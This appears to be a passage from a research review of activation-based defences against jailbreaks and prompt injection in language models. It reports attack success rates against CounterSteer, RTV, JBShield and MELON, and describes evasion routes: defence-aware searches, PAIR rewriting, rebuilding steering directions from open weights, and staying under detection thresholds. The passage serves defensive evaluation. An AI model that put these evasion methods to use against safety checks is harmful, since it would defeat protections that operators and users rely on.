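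The attacker who held the exact vector succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.1% to 13.0%). The attacker who saw only the agent's replies did much better, but the two used different cases, so the rates are not directly comparable. When Russinovich aimed attacks with full access at parameter manipulation, they never did better than an ordinary injection. He attributes this to the way he built the attack and does not present it as proof of robustness.

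The 0 of 12 result is also weak evidence, since the true success rate could be as high as about 24%. The wording search is therefore the best available guide to what CounterSteer fails to stop, even though it required the least access.

The rewriting attack gives somewhat better evidence of robustness. Its success rate against CounterSteer was 14.7% before any rewriting, and six rounds raised it by only 2.8 percentage points. Results were similar on a second model, Qwen3-30B, where the success rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8%. Russinovich did not test more than six rounds, and ran none of these defence-aware attacks on two of his five models.

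CounterSteer moderately reduces the model's performance. On a standard set of agent tasks with no attack, gpt-oss-20b completed 94.4% as many tasks with CounterSteer as without it. Performance fell more when the model had to reason about the steered text. For example, its score for following detailed instructions fell by 15.2 percentage points when those instructions were inside that text.

### Checking several layers at once

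JBShield, an activation-based defence, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke it with a defence-aware attack. In the main tests, the attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and up to 30.7% against the full pipeline. After recalibration, these maximums rose to 64.1% and 38.0%.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), is a detector that flags suspicious requests without changing the activations. RTV measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction for the last five tokens of the request at three layers of Llama-3-8B, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones each have a typical pattern across these numbers, but requests built to beat JBShield matched neither. They looked ambiguous at layer 18 but moved towards the harmful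 pattern by layer 32.

RTV detects such inconsistencies using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group relative to how much the group normally varies. As an example with invented numbers and only two layers, suppose harmless requests average (0.2, 0.2), harmful ones average (−0.3, −0.4), and each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A request at (0, −0.3) is about 10.8 standard deviations from the harmless group and 6.3 from the harmful one. RTV takes the smaller distance, 6.3, and flags the request if it exceeds a threshold.

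The real version also accounts for how the 15 numbers vary together. It needs only harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones for calibration, 100 of each in the main test. At a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar built to beat JBShield.

They then attacked RTV itself, giving the attacker its calibration data and threshold. The better of two attacks had an ASR of 7%. It took an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield's detector, which took about 40. That is more work for the attacker, but it is still a small search. The step counts also don't account for any difference in how long each step takes.

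RTV did worse against some attacks whose inventors knew nothing about it than against the defence-aware attack. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an older method in which one language model rewrites requests for another in ordinary prose. The other 21 of 50 prompts (42%) got past the detector. Some of these may not have produced a harmful answer, so 42% is not an ASR, but it is six times the defence-aware attack's 7% success rate. An attacker who knew about RTV could start with PAIR, so the 7% is best read as the result for one family of attacks.

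### Is the defence strong or the search weak?

A low attack success rate has two main explanations. It may be hard to evade the correction and get a harmful answer at the same time, because the change that achieves one undoes the other. Or the search may have missed attacks that work.

Derya and Sunar favour the explanation that an attacker's two goals conflict under RTV. The attacker has to suppress the model's refusal signal to get an answer, but the same activations have to match the harmless pattern at every layer RTV checks to look harmless. Their attacks suppressed refusal for about 95% of requests, yet rarely evaded the detector. The successful attempts took an average of 181 steps, while most of the others used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed. One would expect this if a few requests were easy to disguise and the rest were impossible.

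A search that gets stuck could also produce this result. If evading RTV and getting a harmful answer were conflicting goals, some requests should have evaded RTV and been refused, but none were. The results show that evasion was difficult for this search, but not that the need for a harmful answer made it difficult.

JRS-Rem plausibly also creates a conflict between evading the correction and getting an answer, since it removes the movement that makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer. But the conflict can't be complete, because the model still answered about 12% of HADES requests after the removal. Something else must be producing those answers, and an attacker could try to make more use of it.

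Several experiments could help to separate the explanations:

- **Search for each goal alone.** If a program can easily evade the detector, and can easily get a harmful answer, but can't do both, that is good evidence of a conflict. If it can't evade the detector even when it ignores the answer, the search may just be poor at evasion.
- **Extend the search.** A success rate that keeps rising with more steps means that the original search stopped too soon. A plateau is more reassuring, particularly if searches with different methods and starting points reach the same one.
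- **Plant a weakness.** The testers could disable the correction at some layers and see whether the attack finds the gap. If it misses a gap that they know is there, its failure against the full correction means little.
- **Change the activations directly.** The testers could look for any activations that pass the defence and still lead to a harmful answer. If none exist, the conflict is real. If some do, the remaining question is whether an actual text or image can produce them.

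Derya and Sunar cite some evidence from the last kind of experiment. Bailey and colleagues got past similar detectors by searching for inputs that produced both harmful answers and harmless-looking activations. Those attackers could change the model's numerical inputs, which a user who types text can't do. The detectors also used whole activations, whereas RTV uses only their alignment with the refusal direction. The result shows that an attacker can sometimes achieve both goals at once, but not that RTV would fail.

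Russinovich offers a good example of the opposite finding. For one way of weakening CounterSteer, he compared how much an attacker would need to change the activations with how much real text could change them. A 25% change was enough to restore some attacks, but text could produce a change of only about 1%. This gap explains why that attack failed on gpt-oss-20b, which a low success rate alone could not do.

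On present evidence, none of these low rates can serve as an upper limit on what a better attack could achieve. 

### Secrecy, thresholds and open weights

Keeping the correction secret made attacks somewhat harder in one test, but most still succeeded. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a hidden instruction and flags any action that the agent repeats. Their search for a working attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

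Secrecy helps even less when the model's weights are public, because an attacker can compute a similar direction. Russinovich rebuilt the vector with his published method, and the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the one in use. He used the same examples as the original, which made a close match more likely. Directions can also be similar when the examples differ. Wei and colleagues computed jailbreak directions for LLaVA-1.5-7B from three datasets and three kinds of image, and at layer 19 every pair had a similarity above 0.7.

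An attacker can also evade a threshold by keeping a request just below it. Lowering the threshold leaves less room for this but changes more of the harmless requests. CounterSteer has no threshold to evade, but its fixed strength still limits what it can stop. Some blandly worded injections got through because they relied little on the direction it removes. AlphaSteer has no threshold either, but it applies almost no correction to a malicious request that its matrix doesn't distinguish from harmless ones.

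A threshold does not always weaken a defence. AGRI, which intervenes only when a classifier detects an injection, held the rewriting attack's success rate on gpt-oss-20b to 14.3%, compared with 17.5% for CounterSteer. But it also reduced the agent's performance on harmless tasks to 78% of normal.

These corrections can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer and wants harmful answers. A correction is a step in the software that runs the model, so whoever controls that software can switch it off. JRS-Rem and similar methods can therefore restrain only the users of a service whose operator keeps the correction on.

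Prompt injection is different because the person running the agent is the intended victim and wants the correction to stay on. As Russinovich points out, having the weights doesn't give an attacker access to that person's tools or passwords. The attacker can use a private copy of the model to prepare an injection, but the injection still has to work against the protected agent.
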